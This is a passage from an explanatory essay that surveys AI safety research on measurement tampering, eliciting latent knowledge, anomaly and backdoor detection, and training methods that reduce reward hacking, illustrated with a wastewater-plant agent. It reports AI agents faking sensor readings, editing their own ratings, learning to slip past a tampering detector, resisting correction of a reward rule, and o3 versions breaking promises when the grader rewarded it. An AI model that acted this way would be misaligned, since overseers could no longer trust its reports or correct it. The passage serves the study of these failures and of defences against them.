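Suhr and colleagues also tried the method on 5,000 New York taxi trips. One record showed a distance of 9.4 miles in 12 seconds. The fare was $2.50 and the trip began and ended in almost the same place, so the recorded distance was wrong. Another record showed a fare of $52 for 1.8 miles, which was unusual but correct. The tip and the total were in line with the fare, and $52 was the flat rate for trips to or from JFK airport.

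In tests on laboratory equipment with known causes and effects, the method identified 90% of the true sources of medium-sized disturbances. It did poorly when the disturbances were weak, and it usually did worse when software had to work out the causal diagram from the data. The second problem should matter less for the city, which already knows which way its river flows.

The method fails if the false reading has effects of its own. For example, if an automatic controller sets the methanol dose from the probes, a false reading of 6 will make it cut the dose, and the real nitrate level will rise. The city would have to add an arrow from the reading to the dose. It should also ignore anything people do because of the reading, such as reopening a beach, since that would happen whether or not the water was clean.

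### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes nobody can measure the consequences in time, but an AI model may still contain information about what happened. Suppose the city trains a model to predict the probes' readings from the maintenance orders, the methanol doses and the incoming sewage. To predict a reading of 6 in a month when the dose implies 14, the model has to take the hose into account. Information about the hose is therefore somewhere inside the model, but the model outputs only the predicted reading.

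The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, posed the general problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and planning software searches for actions that lead to good footage. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering that the footage does not show, and the problem is how to train the model to report it.

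ARC usually illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the footage looks the same as if nothing had happened. A model that predicts the footage from the robber's movements would have to keep track of the swap, but someone who sees only its predictions would think the diamond was safe.

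### Why correct feedback may not produce an honest model

An obvious approach is to ask the model questions and reward it for correct answers, but the evaluator can reward only answers they believe to be correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of agent that this training could produce. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator will consider true.

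Suppose the city asks whether the plant complied in each of 100 past months. If its engineer marks every answer correctly, a well-informed honest agent and an evaluation simulator both score 100. If a hose fools the engineer in five months, the honest agent scores 95 and the simulator still scores 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" agent (one that earns as much reward as possible in every situation) will be a simulator.

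Their main theorem concerns a more favourable case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in a situation that training does not cover. A training procedure that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce a simulator and cannot guarantee an honest agent, because the two behave identically during training. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards depends on the same sort of ambiguity.

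The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training procedures favour some solutions over others, and honest reporting might be easier to learn than predicting an engineer's mistakes. ARC expects it to be easier in simple test worlds, but that is weak evidence about a large model trained on human writing, because such writing already contains plenty of information about what people believe.

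The theorem also covers only feedback on the agent's behaviour. A developer who can examine the agent's internal workings has more information, and Friedl and colleagues suggest future research on feedback that uses it. But they assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables. If the agent has no concept that corresponds to "compliant", it is unclear what would count as an honest answer.

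### Four datasets of fake positives

In 2023, Roger and colleagues tested several ways of looking inside a model to separate real positives from fake positives, the cases where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. They built four datasets for these tests. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector never sees during training.

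| Dataset | What the text contains | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber change a list that starts with a diamond | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed form includes "Diamond" | The diamond is gone, but a hard rock and two rewritten checks hide the loss | 25,000 |
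| Generated stories | An AI system's plan to earn a set profit by a deadline | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The system forges all three | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Instructions to change a passage in certain ways if certain conditions hold | Whether the changed passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The main condition does not hold, but other conditions add similar features | 5,313 |
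| Function correctness | A program, its description and 5–10 tests | The result of each test | The program passes every test but is wrong | 113,560 |

A simple case of the last kind is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes if the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Each dataset has a trusted set of easy examples, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set of harder examples, where some measurements do not. The trusted programs in the last dataset have at most four lines. The city could treat the months when its own staff ran the plant as trusted and the months when the agent ran it as untrusted.

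Roger and colleagues score a detector by how often it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, a measure called the AUROC. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Training these detectors doesn't require anyone to find fake positives, which makes the setup realistic. The true answers are less realistic in two of the datasets, the stories and the text properties, because they are GPT-4's judgements. A high score on those datasets therefore means that the detector agrees with GPT-4.

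### Three ways to look inside the model

All three methods start with a language model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the measurements from the text. As it processes a text, the model produces an embedding, a long list of numbers that it uses to make its predictions. The researchers hope that some combination of these numbers shows whether the diamond is really there. Two of the methods look for this combination with a probe, a simple classifier that adds up the numbers with different weights. This kind of probe is unrelated to a nitrate probe.

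The most successful method uses failed tampering. If two of the vault's measurements indicate that the diamond is there and the third indicates that it is not, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues train a classifier to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then apply it to examples where all the measurements are positive. The method works if successful tampering looks more like failed tampering than like honest work.

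Another method removes the measurement signal. A classifier trained on the trusted set might learn only to recognise that all the measurements are positive, which is equally true of fakes. To prevent this, Roger and colleagues take the average embedding of untrusted examples where every measurement is positive and subtract the average for the other untrusted examples. They scale the difference to length 1 and call it *n*. They then replace each embedding *h* with

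*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *n*)*n*,

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *n*. Finally, they train a classifier on the trusted set to predict from *h*′ whether all the measurements are positive.

To see why this might work, suppose an embedding had only two numbers. The first is 1 if every measurement is positive, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there.

| Example | *h* | *h*′ |
|---|---|---|
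| Real positive | (1, 1) | (−0.10, 0.12) |
| Fake positive | (1, 0) | (0.39, −0.49) |
| Negative | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

These figures are for a case where four out of five positives are real, as in the diamond training data. Real and fake positives now lie on opposite sides of the negatives, so a classifier that learns to score trusted positives above trusted negatives will score fake positives lowest. Embeddings from actual models have many more dimensions and are much less neat.

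The remaining method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the language model itself. The model predicts each measurement separately and also predicts whether all of them will be positive. Roger and colleagues keep training the separate predictions on every example, but they train the overall prediction without the untrusted examples where every measurement was positive. The model then never learns that tampering can lead to a positive overall result, so its overall prediction may come to depend on the diamond.

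### Results on the four datasets

The inconsistency method did best on two of the datasets, scored highest of the methods with published figures on the diamond data, and failed on the last one.

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting single measurements | Result for detecting fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Inconsistency method 0.93, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89 |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | Inconsistency method best, but far from perfect; removing the measurement signal somewhat worse; exclusion fine-tuning poor |
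| Text properties | 0.84 | Inconsistency method better than simple baselines, but well below a classifier trained on the true answers |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | No method better than the simplest baselines |

Another method, which looks for positive examples that seem unlike the trusted ones, scored 0.91 on the diamond data. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond results, writing in one place that four methods come close to matching a classifier trained on the true answers and in another that none does.

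They also doubt their own explanation of why exclusion fine-tuning works. On the diamond data, the method scored 0.89 with the part that keeps training the separate predictions and 0.90 without it, so it probably works there for a different reason than the one they had in mind.

A plausible cause of the failure on function correctness is that honest but faulty programs often pass some tests and fail others, so inconsistent results are not evidence of tampering. The model was also bad at predicting the test results. Nitrate probes at the wastewater plant would likewise sometimes disagree because of slime or a loose wire, so the city should train a detector only on disagreements that are hard to explain without tampering.

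The inconsistency method failed in a more worrying way on a variant of the stories. Roger and colleagues added a statement to each text about whether the auditor's checks would disagree and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The method seems to have learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, rather than whether tampering had taken place. Training a whole model to predict the evidence worked much better than adding a classifier to the measurement predictor, with scores of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

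This resembles the evaluation simulator, though here the ambiguity is inside the model. "There was tampering" and "the overseer would notice tampering" fit the training data equally well. They differ in the cases that matter, where the tampering leaves no trace.

Roger and colleagues also point out that no agent in their tests was trying to evade the detector. They add that the inconsistency method can't handle outside saboteurs, because it can't distinguish cases where the agent protected the measurements from cases where the saboteur succeeded. If a rival contractor often attacked the plant's probes, the detector might flag the months when the agent had fought off an attack.

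### Looking for an unusual reason

ARC proposes a more general approach, mechanistic anomaly detection. The aim is to test whether the model predicts a diamond on camera for the usual reason, rather than to extract the model's information about the diamond. Normally, the model predicts a diamond because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. When the robber installs a fake, the model predicts one because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. An input can look ordinary and still count as anomalous if the model processes it in an unusual way. In 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behaviour, so the approach was more of a research plan than a method.

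In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names, and by a flawed rule when it contained others. They trained detectors on easy questions with the names that called for correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could flag use of the flawed rule on harder questions.

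Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. Averaged over detectors, the scores on five arithmetic tasks ranged from 0.86 to 0.97, but scores on other tasks were erratic. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.91 for Mistral 7B and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable model. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, the average was close to 0.5 for both models.

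They also found a flaw in the earlier version of this test, which had used only the names Alice and Bob. Detection became harder on most tasks with 16 names in each group, so the earlier detectors had probably been recognising the name. The city could make the same mistake if it trained a detector on months when its own staff ran the plant. The detector might learn to recognise the staff's style of writing maintenance orders, and then flag everything the agent writes.

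More recent results are better. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and record how each change affects the model's confidence in its answers on a trusted example and a new one. If the two confidence levels rise and fall together, the answers probably depend on the same internal mechanism. A new example is suspicious if the model's confidence on it doesn't rise and fall with its confidence on any trusted example.

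The researchers tested this method on backdoors, which are hidden rules trained into a model that make it misbehave when it meets a trigger. In one test, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.98, while the best of four other detectors scored 0.76. In another test, the researchers had trained the model to make its internal activity look the same with and without the trigger. The method scored 1.00, while the other detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91. On Llama 3.1 8B with a simpler trigger, the method scored about 0.99.

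These scores are impressive, but the disguise was designed to fool detectors that examine internal activity, and this method does not examine it. An agent trained to evade the new method might succeed. The method also needs more computation than its rivals, and it needs examples where the overseer trusts both the model's answer and how the model reached it. A planted backdoor may also be easier to distinguish from normal behaviour than tampering that an agent devises itself, using the same skills it uses for honest work.

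A reading can also be unusual without being false. If the agent finds a better way to remove nitrate, the low readings will have a new cause, and a detector may flag them just as it would flag readings caused by the hose. Roger and colleagues allow for this by including real positives that look different from the trusted set, which a good detector must not flag.

### What a detector's score is worth

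Even a detector with a score of 0.93 would raise many false alarms at the plant. Suppose twenty plants report 240 compliant months, and two of those months are fake. Assume also that the detector's scores for real and fake months follow two separate bell curves of the same width. The table shows what happens if the city sets the threshold to catch 95% of fakes.

| AUROC | Real months flagged | False alarms among 238 real months |
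|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 161 |
| 0.93 | 33% | 78 |
| 0.98 | 10% | 25 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 12 |

The city could use the detector to decide which months to investigate rather than which bonuses to withhold, since no operator would sign a contract that withheld a third of the bonuses it had earned. At a score of 0.93, the detector would flag about 80 months, including the fakes it catches. Testing the stored bottles from those months would cost about a third as much as testing all 240, and would probably expose both fakes. Readings from hidden probes could help in the same way.

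A developer who uses the detector to filter training data can tolerate more false alarms. Roger and colleagues argue that denying reward to an honest success does less harm than rewarding a fake one. Leaving out the most suspicious third of the months wastes data, but the agent still learns from the rest.

The city also has to choose the threshold without knowing which months are fake. On the diamond data, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the detectors' scores, one for the suspected fakes and one for the rest. They aimed to let 5% of fakes through, and the two detectors let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But fakes were common in that data, and two fakes among 240 months are too few to fit a curve. The city would have to create more fakes in a simulation of the plant or investigate as many months as it can.

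### Tasks without good measurements

The measurement-tampering detectors need several measurements that would be reliable if nobody interfered with them. Roger and colleagues think overseers can get such measurements for many tasks, such as running a power plant. An AI system running the plant might buy electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters, but these failures are concrete and happen quickly, so a varied enough set of measurements should reveal them unless the system tampers with those too.

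This may be too optimistic, because robust and redundant measurements may not exist for the most important tasks people want to give advanced AI systems. A government that asks for an economic strategy, or a laboratory that asks for a new line of research, may have to wait years to find out whether the work was good. Roger and colleagues expect overseers to judge most actions within about a week. They concede that if people can recognise good AI safety research only once it has produced a complete solution, even perfect tampering detection would not expose a system that was deliberately doing poor research.

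Keeping nitrate below 10 mg/L is the easier version of the plant's task, because probes, bottles and a downstream station can all measure it this month. Keeping the river healthy for the next twenty years is harder, because fish and insects also depend on the weather, the farms upstream and chemicals that nobody has thought to test for. A detector might correctly classify every reading as genuine while the agent ruins the river in a way that none of the instruments can pick up. The city can pay the bonus for nitrate, but it should have ecologists judge the river's health and let them examine whatever they think matters.

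## Training agents so that tampering brings them less

An agent that learns from its score still gains from undetected tampering, even when locks make tampering harder and detectors make it riskier. The developer can reduce that gain by changing what they reward during training or how a reward changes the agent.

### How training teaches tampering

Reinforcement learning makes a model's actions more likely if a high score followed them. One widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average.

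Suppose the wastewater agent attempts the same difficult month eight times in a simulator. In seven attempts it doses the tanks properly, but the month still fails and scores 0. In the eighth it orders a hose "to keep the probes clean", and the month passes and scores 1. The average score is 1/8, so the hose attempt is 7/8 above average and each honest attempt is 1/8 below. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to order the hose and less likely to dose properly. This happens even if the agent doesn't understand what the hose did to the readings, and the developer may never find out.

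Training can also spread habits that merely accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model, trained with GRPO, in which reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Another trait had no effect on reward but became more common when it was correlated with that quality. It could not spread if none of the available actions had it. Similarly, training can't reinforce using the hose until the agent tries it, but an agent that runs thousands of simulated months and can order any maintenance will probably try it eventually.

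### Which paths lead to the score

To find out where an agent could gain from tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. A simple version for the plant has three paths:

orders → nitrate in the river → readings → score

orders → condition of the probes → readings → score

orders → scoring rule → score

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its actions to its reward. The city wants the agent to use only the path that runs through the river. If a redesign removes another path, the agent has no reason to tamper there, however capable it becomes. But a diagram can't show that an agent will use a path that exists.

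Everitt and colleagues propose different remedies for tampering with the scoring rule (reward function tampering) and with what the rule receives (input tampering).

### When the agent can change the rule

One remedy for reward function tampering is to have the agent judge all its plans by the rule in force today. An ordinary agent maximises the total of

*R*(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>; *φ*<sub>*t*</sub>),

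where *φ*<sub>*t*</sub> is whatever rule applies at time *t*. With the remedy, an agent that makes its plan at time *k* maximises the total of

*R*(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>; *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>).

Suppose the agent considers lowering the city's fault cut-off from 40 to 10, so that the program discards readings of 14. The month would then pass under tomorrow's rule, but today's rule would still count those readings and fail the month, so the agent gains nothing from the change.

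If the city wants to correct the rule next week, the agent will follow the corrected rule from then on, which looks like a loss when judged by today's rule. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to prevent the correction. Another design avoids the problem by having the agent plan as if today's rule would also govern all its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues compare these designs by working out what an ideal agent of each type would do in a small game. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward rule mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. Visiting the user corrects the rule, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

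| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Changes the rule so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses today's rule and considers its future self | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses today's rule and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor changes the rule, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's statements as evidence of the real goal | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

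The proofs for agents that use today's rule assume that the rule affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails if, for example, other companies can read the rule, because the agent might then change it to appear more cooperative.

The agent in the last row never observes the real goal, so the designer has to specify in advance how people's statements relate to what they want. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent also has a reason to seek more information, which is usually good but might lead it to interrogate the user.

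### When the agent can change the readings

None of this stops the agent from using the hose, which changes the probe readings but not the rule. For this kind of tampering, called input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent according to what it believes about the river instead of what the probes show. An agent that orders the hose expects the probes to read 6 but still believes the river is at 14, so ordering the hose earns it nothing.

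This requires a reward function that can correctly interpret the agent's beliefs, which is the problem ARC posed with the diamond in the vault. If the interpretation has gaps, the agent can look for beliefs that the reward function misreads. Training also has to encourage the agent's model of the world to keep track of the river. A model trained only to predict the five probes may not do this, but one that also has to predict the technician's bottle will make better predictions if it keeps track of the river.

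A second option is to base the reward on the agent's entire history of actions and readings. If some fixed way of running the plant reliably produces clean water, a function that rewards only those actions would prevent tampering. But a developer who could write that function could simply program the plant to take them.

These results are about ideal agents that plan to maximise a known quantity. Real training adjusts a model's weights step by step, and it isn't always clear what the resulting model will pursue.

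### Rating an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval is a more practical method, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, designed for agents that can interfere with their own feedback. It uses ratings from a supervisor instead of measured results. At each step:

1. The agent draws an action at random according to its current habits, and carries it out.
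2. It separately draws a second action in the same way and asks the supervisor to rate it.
3. Training makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating that arrives.

Suppose the agent can either dose the tanks or edit the file that stores its ratings. Editing adds 5 points to the next rating the agent receives. The supervisor rates dosing 1 and editing 0. If the supervisor always rates the action the agent has just taken, dosing earns 1 and editing earns 0 + 5 = 5, so the agent learns to edit.

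Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and currently does each half the time. Four combinations are equally likely.

| Action taken | Action rated | True rating | Rating that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Dose | 1 | 1 |
| Dose | Edit | 0 | 0 |
| Edit | Dose | 1 | 6 |
| Edit | Edit | 0 | 5 |

The average rating received is 3.5 for dosing and 2.5 for editing. Editing inflates both averages equally, so dosing still averages 1 point higher and the agent gradually learns to dose, even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering. Larger falsifications make the ratings noisier, which slows learning.

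The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real situations, since some acts may improve only their own ratings. Suppose editing adds 5 points to ratings of editing and does not change ratings of dosing. If the agent edits with probability *p*, the average rating for editing is 5*p*, while the average for dosing is still 1. Training then discourages editing if *p* is below 0.2 and encourages it if *p* is above 0.2. The method could therefore still work if the agent rarely tampers at first, which Uesato and colleagues also suspect.

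Running the hose may be an act of this kind. If the engineer relies on the probes to judge whether a plan is working, running the hose makes continuing to run it look like a good plan.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in the simulator that Kumar and colleagues had built to study tampering. An agent collects apples in a 3D world. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

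An episode counts as tampering if the feedback that arrived ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the measured reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, on a reward the agent cannot falsify | 6% | 14.8 |

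Judging by the last row, an agent disturbs the blocks roughly 6% of the time when it gains nothing from doing so. With another learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

Most of the improvement came from replacing measured rewards with approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18% even without decoupling. But the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from rewards the agent could not falsify. At a real plant, someone would have to supply equally good ratings without such a network. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate.

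The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against it, the agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each one slightly, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose another use for a detector. When the detector flags a cheat, the training program lets the model learn from that attempt but stores the changes in a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In the paper's experiments, the deletion also removed cheats that the detector had missed, perhaps because similar cheats draw on the same parameters. The researchers tested only small models and simple detectors.

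### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation reduces the gain from tampering without needing ratings or a detector. The agent chooses at random among the options that score above a cut-off, instead of taking the one with the highest score. The 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, whose no-free-lunch theorem shows why an agent cannot learn the truth from scores alone, also proves a limit on how much a quantilising agent can lose.

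Suppose the agent can run the plant in *N* ways, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and at most *q* of the scores are false. It chooses among the options that score at least *δ*. The theorem assumes that good options are plentiful, so that at least a share 1 − *δ* of all options are truly worth *δ* or more. The agent then has at least (1 − *δ*)*N* options to choose from. Even if all *q* false options are among them and worth nothing, the average true value is at least

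*δ* × (1 − *q*/((1 − *δ*)*N*)).

This is highest when *δ* = 1 − √(*q*/*N*). Compared with a perfect choice worth 1, the agent's average loss is then at most

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*N*))²,

which is less than 2√(*q*/*N*).

With 100 ways to run the plant and at most four false scores, the best cut-off is 0.8. At least 20 options pass it, and at most four of those have false scores. The agent therefore picks an option with a true score at least 80% of the time and gets at least 0.8 from it. Its average is at least 0.64, so it loses at most 0.36 on average, whereas an agent that always picks the highest score could lose nearly everything.

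| False scores among 100 options | Best cut-off | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

This protection makes the agent do worse on average even when every score is true. If the values are spread evenly, a random choice among options above 0.8 is worth 0.9 on average, while the best option is worth 1.

A bigger difficulty is that the guarantee depends on how rare the false options are. The agent can combine the hose with any dosing plan, so half of its possible plans might use the hose. Those plans' scores would be false, and the guarantee would be nearly useless.

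The designer can avoid this problem by drawing the options from plans that experienced operators would make. Suppose one such plan in 10,000 includes the hose. If the agent picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of plans, its chance of picking one with the hose is at most 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. Over a year of monthly plans, the chance of picking at least one could still reach about 11%. Picking from the best 10% would reduce the monthly maximum to 0.1%, but the agent would run the plant less well. With either cutoff, the agent would never invent a treatment that no operator would think of.

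### Judging steps instead of results

Approval is one form of process supervision, in which an overseer judges how the agent works instead of what it achieves. Much of the early evidence came from arithmetic. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared rewarding correct final answers with judging the steps on school mathematics problems, and both produced about as many correct answers. But to get the reasoning right as well, a model needed feedback on its steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The steps matter more when an agent can tamper with a measurement, for example by using a hose to lower a nitrate reading, than in a textbook exercise, where faulty reasoning behind a correct answer is harmless.

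Judging individual steps helps against tampering only if later results can't reward earlier steps. Suppose the agent asks for access to the city's payment records in March and changes "failed" to "compliant" in June. Ordinary training would credit the bonus to both actions. Myopic training rewards each action only for its own rating, so the June change adds nothing to the reward for requesting access. The engineer can rate the request low because they see no particular benefit in granting it, without having to guess why the agent wants access.

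MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, applies this idea to language models. The agent looks only one step ahead, while the overseer rates each step by its likely long-term effects. The agent can therefore learn to take useful preparatory steps, provided the overseer recognises them as useful.

The apple experiments show the benefit and the limit of short-sighted training. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling did not seek out blocks to move, but when they came across one while collecting apples, they threw it to raise their feedback, then carried on with the task. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a single step may be large enough to contain a whole tampering scheme. For example, the step "carry out this month's maintenance plan" could include using the hose, so the engineer would have to rate individual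 work orders.

The engineer also has to rate each order before seeing its results. If the engineer waits for the probe readings and then approves any order that came before a 6, the agent is again learning from the measured outcome.

### Trade-R1

Measured results can also mislead an agent when they reflect luck. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) address this by combining results with a check on reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to choose Chinese stocks based on each day's financial news. The basic reward *r* was how much the chosen stocks beat the market over the next ten days, after trading costs.

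A second language model gave each answer a reasoning score *s* from 0 to 1. It first received the passages of news most relevant to the chosen stocks. It then judged whether the evidence supported the reasoning, whether the reasoning led to the decision, and whether the evidence supported the decision. The average of these three judgements was *s*. In the most successful version, the reward was

*r* × (0.5 + *s*) after a gain, and *r* × (2 − *s*) after a loss.

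| Result against the market | Reward if *s* = 0 | Reward if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Loss of 4% | −8% | −4% |

A lucky gain with poor reasoning therefore still earns a third as much as a well-reasoned one. Losses need a separate formula because multiplying *r* by *s* would let the model reduce its penalty by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried that simpler formula, the average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable choices and 0.578 on losing ones.

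They tested the models on later news, from July to October 2025, and on US stocks, which the training had not covered.

| Model | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% |
| Trained on *r* + 2*s* | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% |
| Trained with the formulas above | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% |

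Training on returns alone made the model's explanations much worse while its profits in China rose. An overseer who looked only at the account would have missed the decline in the explanations. The reasoning check prevented it without reducing profits.

The evidence for better trading is weaker. On US stocks, the untrained model earned more on average than any trained one. The best trained model's US return had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points across training runs, so its lead over the model trained on returns alone could be chance.

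Training rewarded the reasoning scores, so high scores are weaker evidence of good reasoning than they would otherwise be. Checking whether an explanation fits a decision also doesn't show whether the model made the decision for that reason or invented the explanation afterwards. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed point and say that longer training might have taught the model to fool the judge. The model in this experiment couldn't alter market returns, so although adding the judge gave some protection against luck, it also introduced a measurement the model could manipulate.

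### What approval costs

An approver who does not understand a good plan will probably rate it poorly. Suppose the agent discovers that cutting the air supply to one tank at night helps the bacteria remove more nitrate. An engineer who has only seen low air levels kill bacteria might rate this plan 0.2 and a routine increase in methanol 0.6. Training on these ratings would teach the agent the routine plan, while training on measured nitrate would reward the better one. This is the main reason to use outcomes.

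Decoupling makes the engineer's job harder because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, the supervisor has to imagine the effects of an action that the agent did not take. They mention using AI systems to help the supervisor, for example by having two systems debate a plan, but their experiments assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate from the start.

The agent can also manipulate the person who approves its work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to satisfy. At the plant, the agent might describe the hose as "probe maintenance" because engineers rate that highly. Decoupling does not prevent this, because a misleading description raises the rating of the action it describes. The city could remove the agent's explanation before the engineer rates the work order, and show the engineer past orders whose true effects the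 city has established.

### Does training make models favour their grader?

Any of these methods could produce an agent that behaves well only because it expects a good grade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing what models believe about the program that grades them. Simply telling a model what the grader prefers would not work well, because models often recognise this as a test.

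Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then wrote code without instructions about style. If the copies use the first style 80% of the time when the grader prefers it and 30% when users prefer it, the gap of 50 percentage points shows that the model leans towards the grader. Teaching the model only about the grader's preference would give an ambiguous result, since the model might assume that users want the same thing.

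Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The method identified the right target in nearly all comparisons. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four types of task.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 types of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and EU law. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The trend was clear in short programming problems but uncertain in some other tasks.

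In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then got a coding task it could complete only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other when it believed the grader valued honesty. An overseer who tested it under those conditions would have concluded that further training had improved it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

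Cheating during training may strengthen this tendency. In another comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 percentage points in favour of the grader, and a version trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86. The gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment that did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain the negative result, but it at least suggests that reinforcement learning does not turn every model into a reward-seeker.

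Variety in training tasks could matter because a trick like the hose earns reward only at a plant with probes, while "find out what the grader rewards" works in almost any task. If a developer spreads the same amount of training over a thousand kinds of task, each narrow trick gets little reinforcement but the general strategy gets a lot. *Physics of RL* reaches this conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

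Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and researchers from several AI organisations, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework divides the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures that cause it, so that developers can measure each pressure. The researchers have checked it on several models and training setups.

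The city could find it hard to tell a reward-seeking agent from a reliable one. The reward-seeking agent would keep the river clean as long as it believed that the score depended on the river, but it might order the hose once it learned that the score depended only on the probes. Decoupled approval stops training from directly reinforcing interference with the ratings, but the agent may still learn that pleasing the supervisor is the goal.

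### What each method needs

Most of these methods have been through little more than games and small models, and none of the tests involved a physical plant.

| Method | What it needs | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging plans by today's rule | An agent that plans, and a rule that affects the world only through the agent's actions | Proofs and small worked examples |
| Rewarding beliefs | A reliable way to interpret what the agent believes | Proofs and small worked examples |
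| Quantilisation | Many good options, few of them with false scores | Proofs and a small grid world |
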